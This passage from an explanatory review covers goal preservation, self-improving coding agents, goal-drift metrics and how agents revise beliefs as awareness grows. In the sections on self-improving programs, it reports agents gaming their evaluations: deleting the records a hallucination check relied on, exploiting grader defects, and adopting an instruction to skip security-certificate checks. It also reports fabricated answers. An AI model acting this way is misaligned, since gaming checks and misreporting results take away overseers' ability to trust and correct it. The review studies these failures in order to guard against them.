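*d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)*, where *c* is less than 1

For example, if *F* halves a number and adds 3, applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, while starting from 20 gives 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 6, which is the fixed point because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. The theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeatedly applying *F* approaches it from any starting point. It assumes that *F* maps every point in the space to a point in the same space, that the same *c* works for every pair, and that the space has no gaps, meaning that any sequence whose members get ever closer together approaches a point in the space.

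In Goertzel's application, a "point" is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, including its goals. *F* describes how that distribution changes over a period in which the agent thinks, acts and modifies itself. He argues informally that the metagoal makes *F* a contraction on average. The agent would then approach a stable pattern in which random events still disturb its goals but the metagoal keeps the changes small.

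The inference from the metagoal to a contraction is doubtful. The metagoal compares one agent's goals at different times, whereas a contraction has to bring any two agents' goals closer together. Suppose goals are points on a number line. One robot's goals move from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and another's move from 10 to 11, then to 11.5, 11.75 and so on towards 12. Both robots satisfy the metagoal with *c* = 0.6, but their goals stay 10 apart.

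Designers should probably be glad that the step fails. If *F* were a contraction, a robot that began with the goal of accurate measurement and one that began with the goal of tidy shelves would end up with the same goals. Those goals would be stable but would not depend on what the designers originally chose. The sum of shrinking changes is more useful for keeping a goal, because it limits how far the robot's goals can move from where they started.

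Goertzel lists several reasons why a real system might not behave as the argument predicts:

- The agent may devote too little effort to the metagoal.
- The environment may disturb its goals faster than the metagoal can settle them.
- Rare events may cause very large changes.
- The distance *d* may leave out differences that matter.
- The agent's development may include sudden jumps.

Choosing *d* looks especially hard. "Supply accurate measurements" and "supply accurate measurements to whoever asks" differ by only a few words, but the second might lead the robot to give confidential results to a stranger. A distance based on wording would be small for this change, while one based on behaviour would require the robot to predict what it would do in situations it has not met.

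The assumption that *F* leads back into the same space is also a problem for a growing agent, because new abilities enlarge its goal space. The robot's designers could start with a space large enough to contain every goal it might have, but they would need a distance measure that covers goals nobody has thought of yet. New knowledge can also change what an old goal refers to, even if its wording stays the same.

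Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem for goals that may change slowly. This theorem does not require *F* to move points closer together, but it does require *F* to be continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and the space to be convex and compact. A convex space contains every mixture of any two of its points. In a compact space, roughly speaking, any infinite sequence of points keeps returning close to some point in the space. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many, and it gives no method for finding them. Goertzel suggests an approximate search that divides the space into ever smaller cells and uses machine learning to choose where to look, which would need far more computing power. An agent's decisions often involve jumps, since a tiny difference in the evidence can change a choice, but Goertzel replies that the probabilities of the agent's states can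 still change smoothly.

Limiting how fast the robot's goals change does not determine where they end up. If they may move by 0.01 a month, they can move by 1.2 in ten years without breaking the limit. But slow change would give the chemists time to notice a problem, and an agent that accepts some change in its goals might be easier to correct than Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

The metagoal also needs protection from the agent's self-modifications. In the simplest version, Goertzel assumes that it stays fixed, although he doubts that unchangeable parts would last in a highly capable system. In other versions, the metagoal and even the measure of distance may change gradually. The robot would then use its current measure to decide whether a new one was close enough, and a series of small revisions could eventually make a large change of goals count as a small one.

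Goertzel presents these arguments as sketches rather than full proofs and thinks developers could already try metagoals in existing systems. He also proposes a hybrid metagoal that lets goals evolve when this seems manageable and holds them steady when the agent is too uncertain. The robot would then need to recognise when it understood its situation well enough to let its goals change, which might be hardest just after an upgrade.

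## Self-improving programs whose objective is set from outside

Metagoals and proofs of goal preservation are meant for agents that could rewrite their own final goals. Most of the self-improving programs that researchers have built are not free to do that. People choose a score, such as the share of programming tasks a program completes. The program then rewrites parts of itself, and an outer procedure uses the results to decide which new versions to keep. Choosing the score settles the final objective but not what the program should improve next. The approach works only as long as the score measures what people care about.

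### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the theoretical model for many of these programs, although it relies on proof instead of test results. According to Pu, Gao and colleagues' *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it can rewrite its own software, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful under its current utility function and axioms. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states the condition as a proven increase in expected utility. A laboratory robot built this way would install a new pipetting routine only after proving that the routine would raise the expected number of accurate measurements. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it would evaluate the change by its present utility function, and it would be subject to the limits on self-proof.

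Useful changes are rarely provable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help one language model and confuse another. Their system tries each change out instead:

1. An archive starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's parameters never change.
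2. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get further tests.
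5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards the others.

Keeping weaker agents helped. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, a bad change made later progress harder.

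After 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the improvements were to tools and working methods, such as viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a particular piece of text instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Many of them also helped in other settings:

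| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after improvement on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after improvement on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. An agent that happens to do well on a small set of tasks is more likely to be selected as the best.

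### Choosing what to improve and which version to develop

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses instrumental goals but not its final objective. Each time a parent proposes a feature, it answers the admission and ranking questions for its own development. The logs limit what it is likely to consider, because they contain only the weaknesses that the test tasks expose. If the laboratory robot improved itself this way and its tests covered only weighing, the logs would not suggest a better way to handle solvents.

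Picking a parent is another ranking decision. A simple version might weight each agent by its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring has a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 40% and has one offspring has a weight of 0.20, so it is four times as likely to become a parent. This spreads effort across more agents, but an agent's current score only imperfectly predicts how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Pappalardo and colleagues' method similarly credits a practice goal for the other goals it helps with.

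As for persistence, a new agent must keep only its ability to edit code. It may lose other skills, which PowerPlay would not allow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself, so one score can measure both. This assumption is reasonable for a coding agent but would fail for the laboratory robot, because weighing more accurately does not make it better at rewriting its software.

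### Changing the procedure for improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. Some related systems can change more of themselves. Gödel Agent, for example, modifies its own code while running and is meant to search the whole space of possible agent designs.

Pu and colleagues distinguish three things such a system might change. For the laboratory robot, these could be a rule to weigh every sample twice, a rule for choosing which past mistakes to learn from, and the procedure for revising that second rule. They use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that also revise that procedure and reuse the revised version.

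A self-modifying program can get better results without getting better at improving itself. SICA, a coding agent that edits itself, raised its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53% over 15 edits. But Pu and colleagues point out that its developers did not compare it with a version whose editing agent stayed the same. A fair comparison would start the old and new improvement procedures from the same agent and give them equal resources. Hyperagents, a later system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure, comes closer to this standard because its developers tested it against a version with a fixed procedure.

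Hyperagents also provides an example of an instrumental goal outliving its purpose. Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the system's benchmark that involved websites with untrusted security certificates. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The laboratory robot that keeps ordering solution for its unused paper strips makes a similar mistake, but skipping a security check can do far more damage than placing an unnecessary order.

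### Higher scores without the repair

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used their system to try to correct a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. One variant reached 1.67 by partly correcting the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the fault remained because the variant had instead removed the records that the automatic check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

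The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found such cases more common when they left it visible. Hiding the code therefore reduces these cases but evidently does not eliminate them.

*EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes a stricter separation for a system that writes skills for another agent. People divide the tasks into training and test sets before the system writes its first skill, and the machine that writes the skills never receives test attempts or scores. This prevents it from copying answers or dropping the tasks it fails. The separation does not help if the grader is faulty, because the same fault affects training and test scores. An earlier version of the system, told to maximise its score on a spreadsheet benchmark, found a defect in the grader and wrote a skill to exploit it.

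In both cases, the program pursued the score people had given it rather than adopting a new final objective, but that score diverged from what they intended. Goal preservation would not have prevented this divergence and might have made it harder to correct.

### Improving the evaluator as well

A fixed test can also limit how far an agent improves. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), researcher Alex Iacob objects that "the test does not merely measure progress, it defines it", so the agent cannot improve beyond what the test can detect. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. Its design builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (Cambridge ML Systems Lab, *who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026).

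In an experiment on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, a reviewer grades the coding agent's changes and itself improves during the search. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the agent passes 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the version with a fixed evaluator. This 7-point gap is evidence that an improving evaluator can help. With its language model set to low reasoning effort, the agent nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort. These scores are not comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%, which comes from a different test and a much older model.

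The evidence for scientific writing is less direct. Papers by the improved writing agents were accepted 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as the baseline's, but a panel of AI agents made those decisions. To counter a bias towards AI writing, Iacob and colleagues selected reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI work. They had a firmer reference for mathematical proofs, because they checked the grader against Olympiad solutions that people had graded.

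Pu and colleagues cite *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a metric can lose its validity when it develops alongside the agent it measures. In that study, a program builds a metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The metric must agree with ten reference items, and the researchers audit it on further items that the program never reads. On three kinds of task, the metric with these safeguards led to 88–110% of the improvement produced by the true answers or the best available scoring guide.

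According to Pu and colleagues, the metric became useless without the safeguards because it passed almost every report, while a separate score for the agent's skills went up. Even with safeguards, the agent learned to exploit the scoring guide for reports. An independent judge identified the exploit, and adding one detector fixed the problem. A judge that considered the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

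When the agent and the evaluator both change, a higher score could come from either change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions and rescoring them. Suppose last month's robot got 60 points from last month's evaluator, and today's robot gets 75 from today's. If today's evaluator gives last month's robot 73, then 13 of the 15 extra points come from a more lenient evaluator and only two from improvement in the robot.

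A fixed set of reference tests makes such comparisons possible, but it gradually stops covering the ways an agent can fail. Tests written before the spectrometer arrived don't check whether the agent misreads a spectrum. The survey proposes adding new tests while keeping the old ones, and scoring some versions of the agent on both sets.

### An index of goal drift

A score for performance may also miss changes in how an agent behaves. As evidence that alignment can shift over a series of updates, Pu and colleagues cite Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, who propose a Goal Drift Index. It compares an agent's current response with its first response to the same task and combines four measures:

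*GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional*

- **Semantic:** the distance in meaning. A model turns each response into a list of numbers, or vector, and the measure is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two vectors.
- **Lexical:** the difference in how often each word or word fragment occurs.
- **Structural:** differences in length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
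- **Distributional:** how far recent responses as a group have moved from the original ones.

Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from a small set of calibration tasks on which people had labelled drift, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. They then gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks. For up to 20 cycles, the model received feedback on its last response and tried again.

| Type of task | First quality score | Final quality score | Mean drift index | Rule violations |
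|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved the least and drifted the most, and 91 of the 170 truthfulness violations were fabrications. The drift index tended to rise over time on 68 of the 189 tasks.

This is weak evidence about self-modification, because only the model's prompts changed, while its parameters and program stayed the same. The process also stopped whenever the index passed 0.44, which helps explain why the averages are below that level. Sahoo and colleagues expect drift would have been worse without their safeguards, but they did not test this. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the cycle limit, 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another.

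An index like this can detect large changes in an agent's subject matter, vocabulary or format. Because it always compares with the first response, it can also detect small changes once they add up to a large one. This fixed comparison is an advantage over a metagoal whose measure of distance may itself be revised.

However, the index measures changes in text, which can be a poor guide to changes in goals. Suppose the laboratory robot starts presenting its results as a table. The four measures might be 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20, for an index of 0.27. If it instead reports that a contaminated solvent is "safe" where it used to write "unsafe", the measures might be 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, for an index of about 0.04. The harmless change looks almost seven times as large. A correction can also raise the index, since a right answer may look very different from a wrong one.

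Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a problem already present in the first response, and that it may fail with a highly capable or deceptive system. The method also covers only the tasks somebody chose to test, so an index based on the robot's written reports would not change if the robot began to neglect the ventilation.

### Who should plan the learning

The systems described so far leave much of the planning to people, who choose the tests and usually the method of improvement. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents cannot keep improving in this way and must learn to plan their own learning. They call this ability intrinsic metacognitive learning and divide it into three parts:

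- knowing what one can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available
- planning what to learn and how
- evaluating whether the plan worked, and changing it if not

They expect fixed methods to fail when the agent moves to a new kind of task or outgrows the method. The laboratory robot may learn to pour by repetition, but repetition alone will not teach it which substance produces which spectrum. An agent that learns by judging its own answers may stop improving once it can solve harder problems than it can check.

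Liu and van der Schaar's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores what it learns as short programs. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager learns every skill by the same method, and Liu and van der Schaar find that few if any agents revise how they learn. They call the link between planning one's own learning and making lasting progress a hypothesis that needs systematic study.

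Liu and van der Schaar do not want agents to take over completely. An agent in full control might get stuck in practice that leads nowhere, or develop aims that conflict with human values. Language models also often misjudge their own abilities, which is a serious weakness in an agent that relies on those judgments to plan. But having people supervise every step would slow the process down. They suggest several ways to share control. People could set the objectives and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over control gradually as the agent proves trustworthy.

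The cases in which agents exploited their graders support keeping at least the evaluation with people. An agent that controls both its training and the measure of its success can raise its score without learning anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring systems with a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose two loops. A fast loop keeps the agent on its present goal, for instance by repeating the original instructions every 20 to 50 steps. In a slow loop, the agent reconsiders the goal or asks a person, but only when the fast loop has repeatedly failed. If the laboratory robot missed its accuracy target for several days despite recalibrating the balance, it would ask the chemists whether the target still made sense.

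This saves the chemists time, but it works only if the robot registers its failures. A robot that exploited a flaw in its accuracy check would record success every day and never ask the chemists. They would still have to measure a few samples themselves, using a method the robot could not alter.

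## Goals when new knowledge reveals new possibilities

Even if nobody tampers with a goal or with the check on it, the goal depends on how the agent describes the world. Suppose the chemists tell the laboratory robot to use only pure solvents, and the robot's model classifies every solvent as either pure or impure. The robot then learns more chemistry and adopts a better model, in which every bottle contains small amounts of many substances. Strictly speaking, no bottle is now pure. Nobody has changed the goal, but the robot can no longer tell which bottles satisfy it. Even if the robot wants to preserve the goal, it has to work out what preserving it would mean.

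### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal refers to states or objects in its model of the world and the agent then replaces that model. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, so the agent cannot apply the definition if it adopts a quantum model that does not include atoms.

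Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent may manipulate what it observes.

The paper instead proposes a method for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one:

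1. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces each observation with a certain probability. Both models use the same actions and observations.
2. A mapping *φ* gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. Another mapping goes from old states to new ones.
3. A score measures how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The score adds up the differences between such predictions and the model's own, for actions and observations and in both directions.
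4. A search program adjusts the two mappings to make the total difference as small as possible.
5. The agent then gives each new state *s* the average utility of the old states *o* it corresponds to: *U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)*.

Suppose the robot's old utilities were 1 for using a pure solvent and 0 for using an impure one, and that the search produces these weights:

| State in the new model | Weight on "pure" | Weight on "impure" | New utility |
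|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing but solvent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A trace of copper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heavy contamination | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0. The robot can now rank all three kinds of bottle, although its original goal covered only two.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand on the right-hand square. The agent can move left or right, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It divided the middle square of the new corridor almost equally between the two inner squares of the old one, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility was 1 for the right-hand end and 0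 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

### What the averaging assumes

In the new model, the robot may know exactly how much copper a bottle contains. The weights then express how well the two old categories fit a known state, but the average treats them as probabilities. An expected utility of 0.5 would be right if the robot thought the bottle was equally likely to be pure or impure. When the robot knows the contents, 0.5 may be wrong for everyone. A chemist who is measuring salt may not care about a trace of copper, so the bottle should get a 1, while for a chemist who is measuring copper it is useless and should get a 0.

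An average also cannot fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. Suppose the new model implies that a mixture gives off a poisonous gas. The translated utility function cannot rate this mixture lower than any other impure solvent, because 0 was the worst value in the old model.

De Blanc's mapping also assumes that states which are similar for prediction are similar in value. The corridor example does not test this, because the agent's goal was a square it could identify by sight. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four squares. The mapping would give the third square of the new corridor a utility of 0.496 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the designers meant "one step from the right-hand end" but wrong if they meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, much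 as Fodor's fridgeons fit the same facts as ordinary particles, and the mapping contains no information about which one the designers meant.

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It applies only to finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and does not cover an agent whose sensors or motors change. It could therefore work for a robot that revises its theory of solvents, but not for one that acquires a spectrometer. De Blanc also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. People often do this easily. For example, learning that tables are mostly empty space doesn't change how they use them. But someone who stops believing in God may have to rethink a good deal. The robot could also ask the chemists how much copper they can tolerate, which would be more reliable than any average.

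### Making room for a new outcome

De Blanc's mapping has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones, but sometimes no mixture is a reasonable match. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered the possibility of reaching India, turning back, or sinking, but could not have considered finding an unknown continent.

An agent that follows the standard Bayesian rule for learning revises its probabilities when it rules out possibilities that it had already considered. The rule does not cover the discovery of a new possibility, because the agent has no earlier probability for it to revise.

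Karni and Vierø start with the actions an agent knows about and the consequences it can imagine. A state of the world specifies one consequence for each action, so two actions and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new. If it instead discovers a third action, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each old state splits into two, one for each consequence the new action could have.

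Besides the usual axioms of expected utility, the result for new consequences uses two assumptions about how the agent's preferences before the discovery relate to those after it:

- The agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before.
- If two actions have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them according to their results in the old states, as it did before.

Karni and Vierø prove that such an agent keeps its old utilities and also keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. For any two old states *A* and *B* that the agent thought possible:

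*P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)*

Reverse Bayesianism holds that when an agent discovers a new possibility, the old ones give up probability to it in proportion to what they had. The name reflects that this is the reverse of ruling out a possibility, when the remaining ones gain its probability in proportion. If *A* and *B* had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new possibility receives 0.2, they share the remaining 0.8 in the same 3 to 2 ratio, so their new probabilities are 0.48 and 0.32.

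The rule does not determine the 0.2 or the utility of the new outcome, and an agent's decision may depend on both. Suppose the robot can wash its flasks in water (utility 4) or try a detergent. It thinks the detergent will work well with probability 0.6 (utility 10) and otherwise have no effect (utility 0). The detergent's expected utility is 6, so the robot should use it. Then the robot realises that the detergent might leave a residue that spoils later measurements.

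| Probability of residue | Utility of residue | Expected utility of the detergent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −10 | 5.2 | Detergent |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 | Detergent |
| 0.2 | −10 | 2.8 | Water |

Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. Economists can infer them from the agent's choices, and they can do the same after a discovery. This is a fair answer for an economist studying people, but it is less useful to a robot's designers, who have to decide how the robot will make those choices. The robot's final goal may help set the utility, since a goal of accurate measurement gives the robot a reason to avoid residues. It would not help with a discovery that affects something the goal doesn't cover.

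An agent could instead set aside some probability in advance for "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. In an example from Schipper's *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025), somebody drawing balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and an unfamiliar colour with probability 1/4. When a green ball appears, green and the colours still unseen share the probability set aside for unfamiliar colours. The usual objection is that nobody has a principled way to choose the catch-all's probability. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this is no reason to do without a catch-all, and that becoming aware of a possibility means learning to distinguish cases previously lumped together. To choose goals, however, an agent would also have to assign the catch-all a utility, and it is even harder to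 say how good or bad an unimagined outcome will be.

### Whether the old ratios should survive

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples that have the same structure but seem to call for different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear somebody singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

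If the new possibility receives 0.2 in each case, these probabilities seem reasonable:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | – | 0.2 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin lands tails, showing a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The coin lands tails, showing Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the probability that some tenant is singing rises to 0.6. With the coin, heads and tails stay equally likely, and the new possibility takes probability only from the lion. An agent that kept the ratios between all its old beliefs would have to give the new possibility a probability of zero in both cases. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule is likely to give the right answer in both. The right answer depends on the agent's attitude to possibilities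 it had not consciously considered, which shows in how surprised it would be to learn that one of them was true.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies by dividing the process into two stages. The agent first decides which of its new propositions correspond to which old ones, and only then extends its probabilities. A reformulated version of the rule can then handle Mahtani's examples. Roussos proposes that agents match propositions conservatively, preserving their earlier reasoning where they can, but describes this proposal as partial. The first stage is similar to de Blanc's problem of matching a new model to an old one, so much of the difficulty remains.

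For example, suppose the robot attributes half of its bad readings to the balance and half to damp powder, the only sample fault it knows about. It then discovers that copper can also spoil a sample. If its records show that the balance caused half of all bad readings, it should leave that probability alone and divide the other half between damp and copper. But if it assigned equal probabilities because it knew of two causes, it should lower both and assign the difference to copper. The robot can choose the right revision only if it has recorded why it held its old beliefs.

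Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late. You suspect an affair, though it could be an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you had not thought of. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, and you do not seem irrational for changing the ratio between the two old explanations.

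Steele and Stefánsson consider three ways to defend the rule:

- **The old beliefs have changed their meaning.** On this view, "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule does not apply. They answer that this move is ad hoc and leaves the rule with little to say.
- **You are correcting careless reasoning.** You could have worked out the new probabilities beforehand. They answer that you lacked a necessary step in the argument until the new possibility occurred to you.
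- **Two things happen in succession.** You first make room for the party in proportion, and then revise your beliefs in a separate step. They answer that nothing happens to prompt a separate step.

They accept that the rule may hold in the restricted settings its supporters developed it for, but deny that there is any general way to change one's beliefs as little as possible when one's awareness grows.

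Even a small doubt about the original probabilities can make an agent break the rule. Schipper describes an agent that considers several sets of probabilities and acts on the one to which it gives the most weight. Suppose the robot gives 90% weight to a set in which the balance and damp are equally likely, and 10% to one in which the balance is twice as likely. When it becomes aware of copper, it finds ten plausible ways to add copper to the first set, each with 9% weight, but only one way to add it to the second, which keeps its 10%. The robot switches to the second set, and the ratio of balance to damp changes from 1:1 to 2:1 although it has learned nothing about the balance. An agent that averaged over all the sets would avoid this jump, so the example is partly an argument against relying on a single set.

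The assumption that matters most for goals is that discovering a new outcome leaves an agent's ranking of old gambles unchanged. Schipper reports that he and Ma could not reject it in a 2017 experiment. However, the participants learned only of extra outcomes in some lotteries, and Schipper expects the assumption to be less plausible for discoveries that transform a person's outlook. For a machine, the assumption is a design choice. It resembles goal preservation, but Karni and Vierø assume it rather than derive it from other properties of the agent.

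### Acting without knowing one's future goals

An agent that expects to learn more may have to act now in a way that suits goals it does not yet have. The economic theory of this problem began with Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). It concerns choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one.

Someone who knows exactly what they will want should value a menu by its best option. Combining two menus would then never produce anything better than the better of the two. But people often prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and meat to one that serves only fish and also to one that serves only meat. Kreps studied preferences in which a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and in which a combined menu can be better than each of the menus that make it up. Under certain conditions, a person with such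 preferences behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. If *s* stands for a possible future taste, the value of menu *A* is:

*V(A) = Σ P(s) × (the highest utility that any option in A has for taste s)*

Suppose the chemists will give the robot one of three new tasks next month, all equally likely, and the robot has to arrange its bench today. A general layout would give it a 0.6 probability of succeeding at whichever task it gets. A specialised layout would raise that probability to 0.9 for one task but make the other two impossible.

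- **General layout:** ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.6
- **Specialised layout:** ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.3

The general layout is twice as good, even though the specialised layout is better for the task it suits. Specialising is better only if one task has a probability above two-thirds, since 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6.

The formula rates each future by the goal the agent will have by then, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. This is harmless while the agent cannot influence which goal it gets. A robot that could influence the chemists' choice might score higher by persuading them to choose the easiest task.

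The calculation also requires a complete list of possible goals with their probabilities, which an agent with a growing goal space does not have. The agent's choices may not reveal the list it does have. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard versions of the theory cannot separate a person's beliefs about future tastes from the tastes themselves. A future goal with probability 0.2 and a utility of 10 contributes as much to the sum as one with probability 0.4 and a utility of 5. If the robot keeps its bench clear for pipetting, the chemists cannot tell whether it does so because it considers pipetting likely or because it considers pipetting important.

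According to a talk abstract from Stockholm University, Stefánsson argues, based on joint work with Steele, that rationality puts surprisingly strict limits on how people can expect to respond to an anticipated growth in awareness, but hardly limits how they respond when one occurs. Committing to a plan can have advantages over staying flexible, but *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on an online forum, warns that an AI system that commits itself early may later discover a consideration that would have changed its plan. For example, it might adopt a bargaining strategy without having conceived of some of the other side's attitudes to fairness.

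### Protecting possible future tasks

Uncertainty about future goals can also give an agent a reason to avoid damage that its present goal does not mention. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) observe that side effects matter partly because people may later want something else done in the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, it cannot put flowers in that vase when someone later asks it to. Like Amodei and colleagues, they connect side effects with the frame problem. Their method uses a set of possible future tasks, which a program can generate automatically, so a designer does not have to list what the agent should leave alone.

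Each future task is to reach some state of the environment. If the agent in state *s* needs *Nᵢ(s)* steps to complete task *i*, the task has a value of:

*Vᵢ(s) = γ^Nᵢ(s)*

Because of the discount factor γ, quicker tasks have higher values, and impossible ones have a value of zero. When the present task ends, the agent receives an extra reward:

*extra reward = β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)*

Here *F(i)* is the probability of task *i*, and *β* sets how much future tasks count. Krakovna and colleagues make *F(i)* equal for all states. The agent also receives a small share of this reward at each earlier step. They choose the largest *β* that still lets the agent complete its current task.

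Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are three possible future tasks, each two steps away. Each has a value of 0.81, so the average is also 0.81. If the robot breaks a flask that one of the tasks requires, the average falls to 0.54. With a large enough *β*, the robot will walk round the flask, even though flasks are not part of its present goal.

An older method rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, which is equivalent to having only one future task. The method fails when the present task makes a return impossible. For example, a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette loses the reward once it breaks them, and the method then gives it no reason not to set the kitchen on fire.

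Rewarding future tasks creates a new problem, however. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To prevent it, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing. In an environment without chance events, if the real agent needs *n* steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs *n′*, the value becomes:

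*Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′)*

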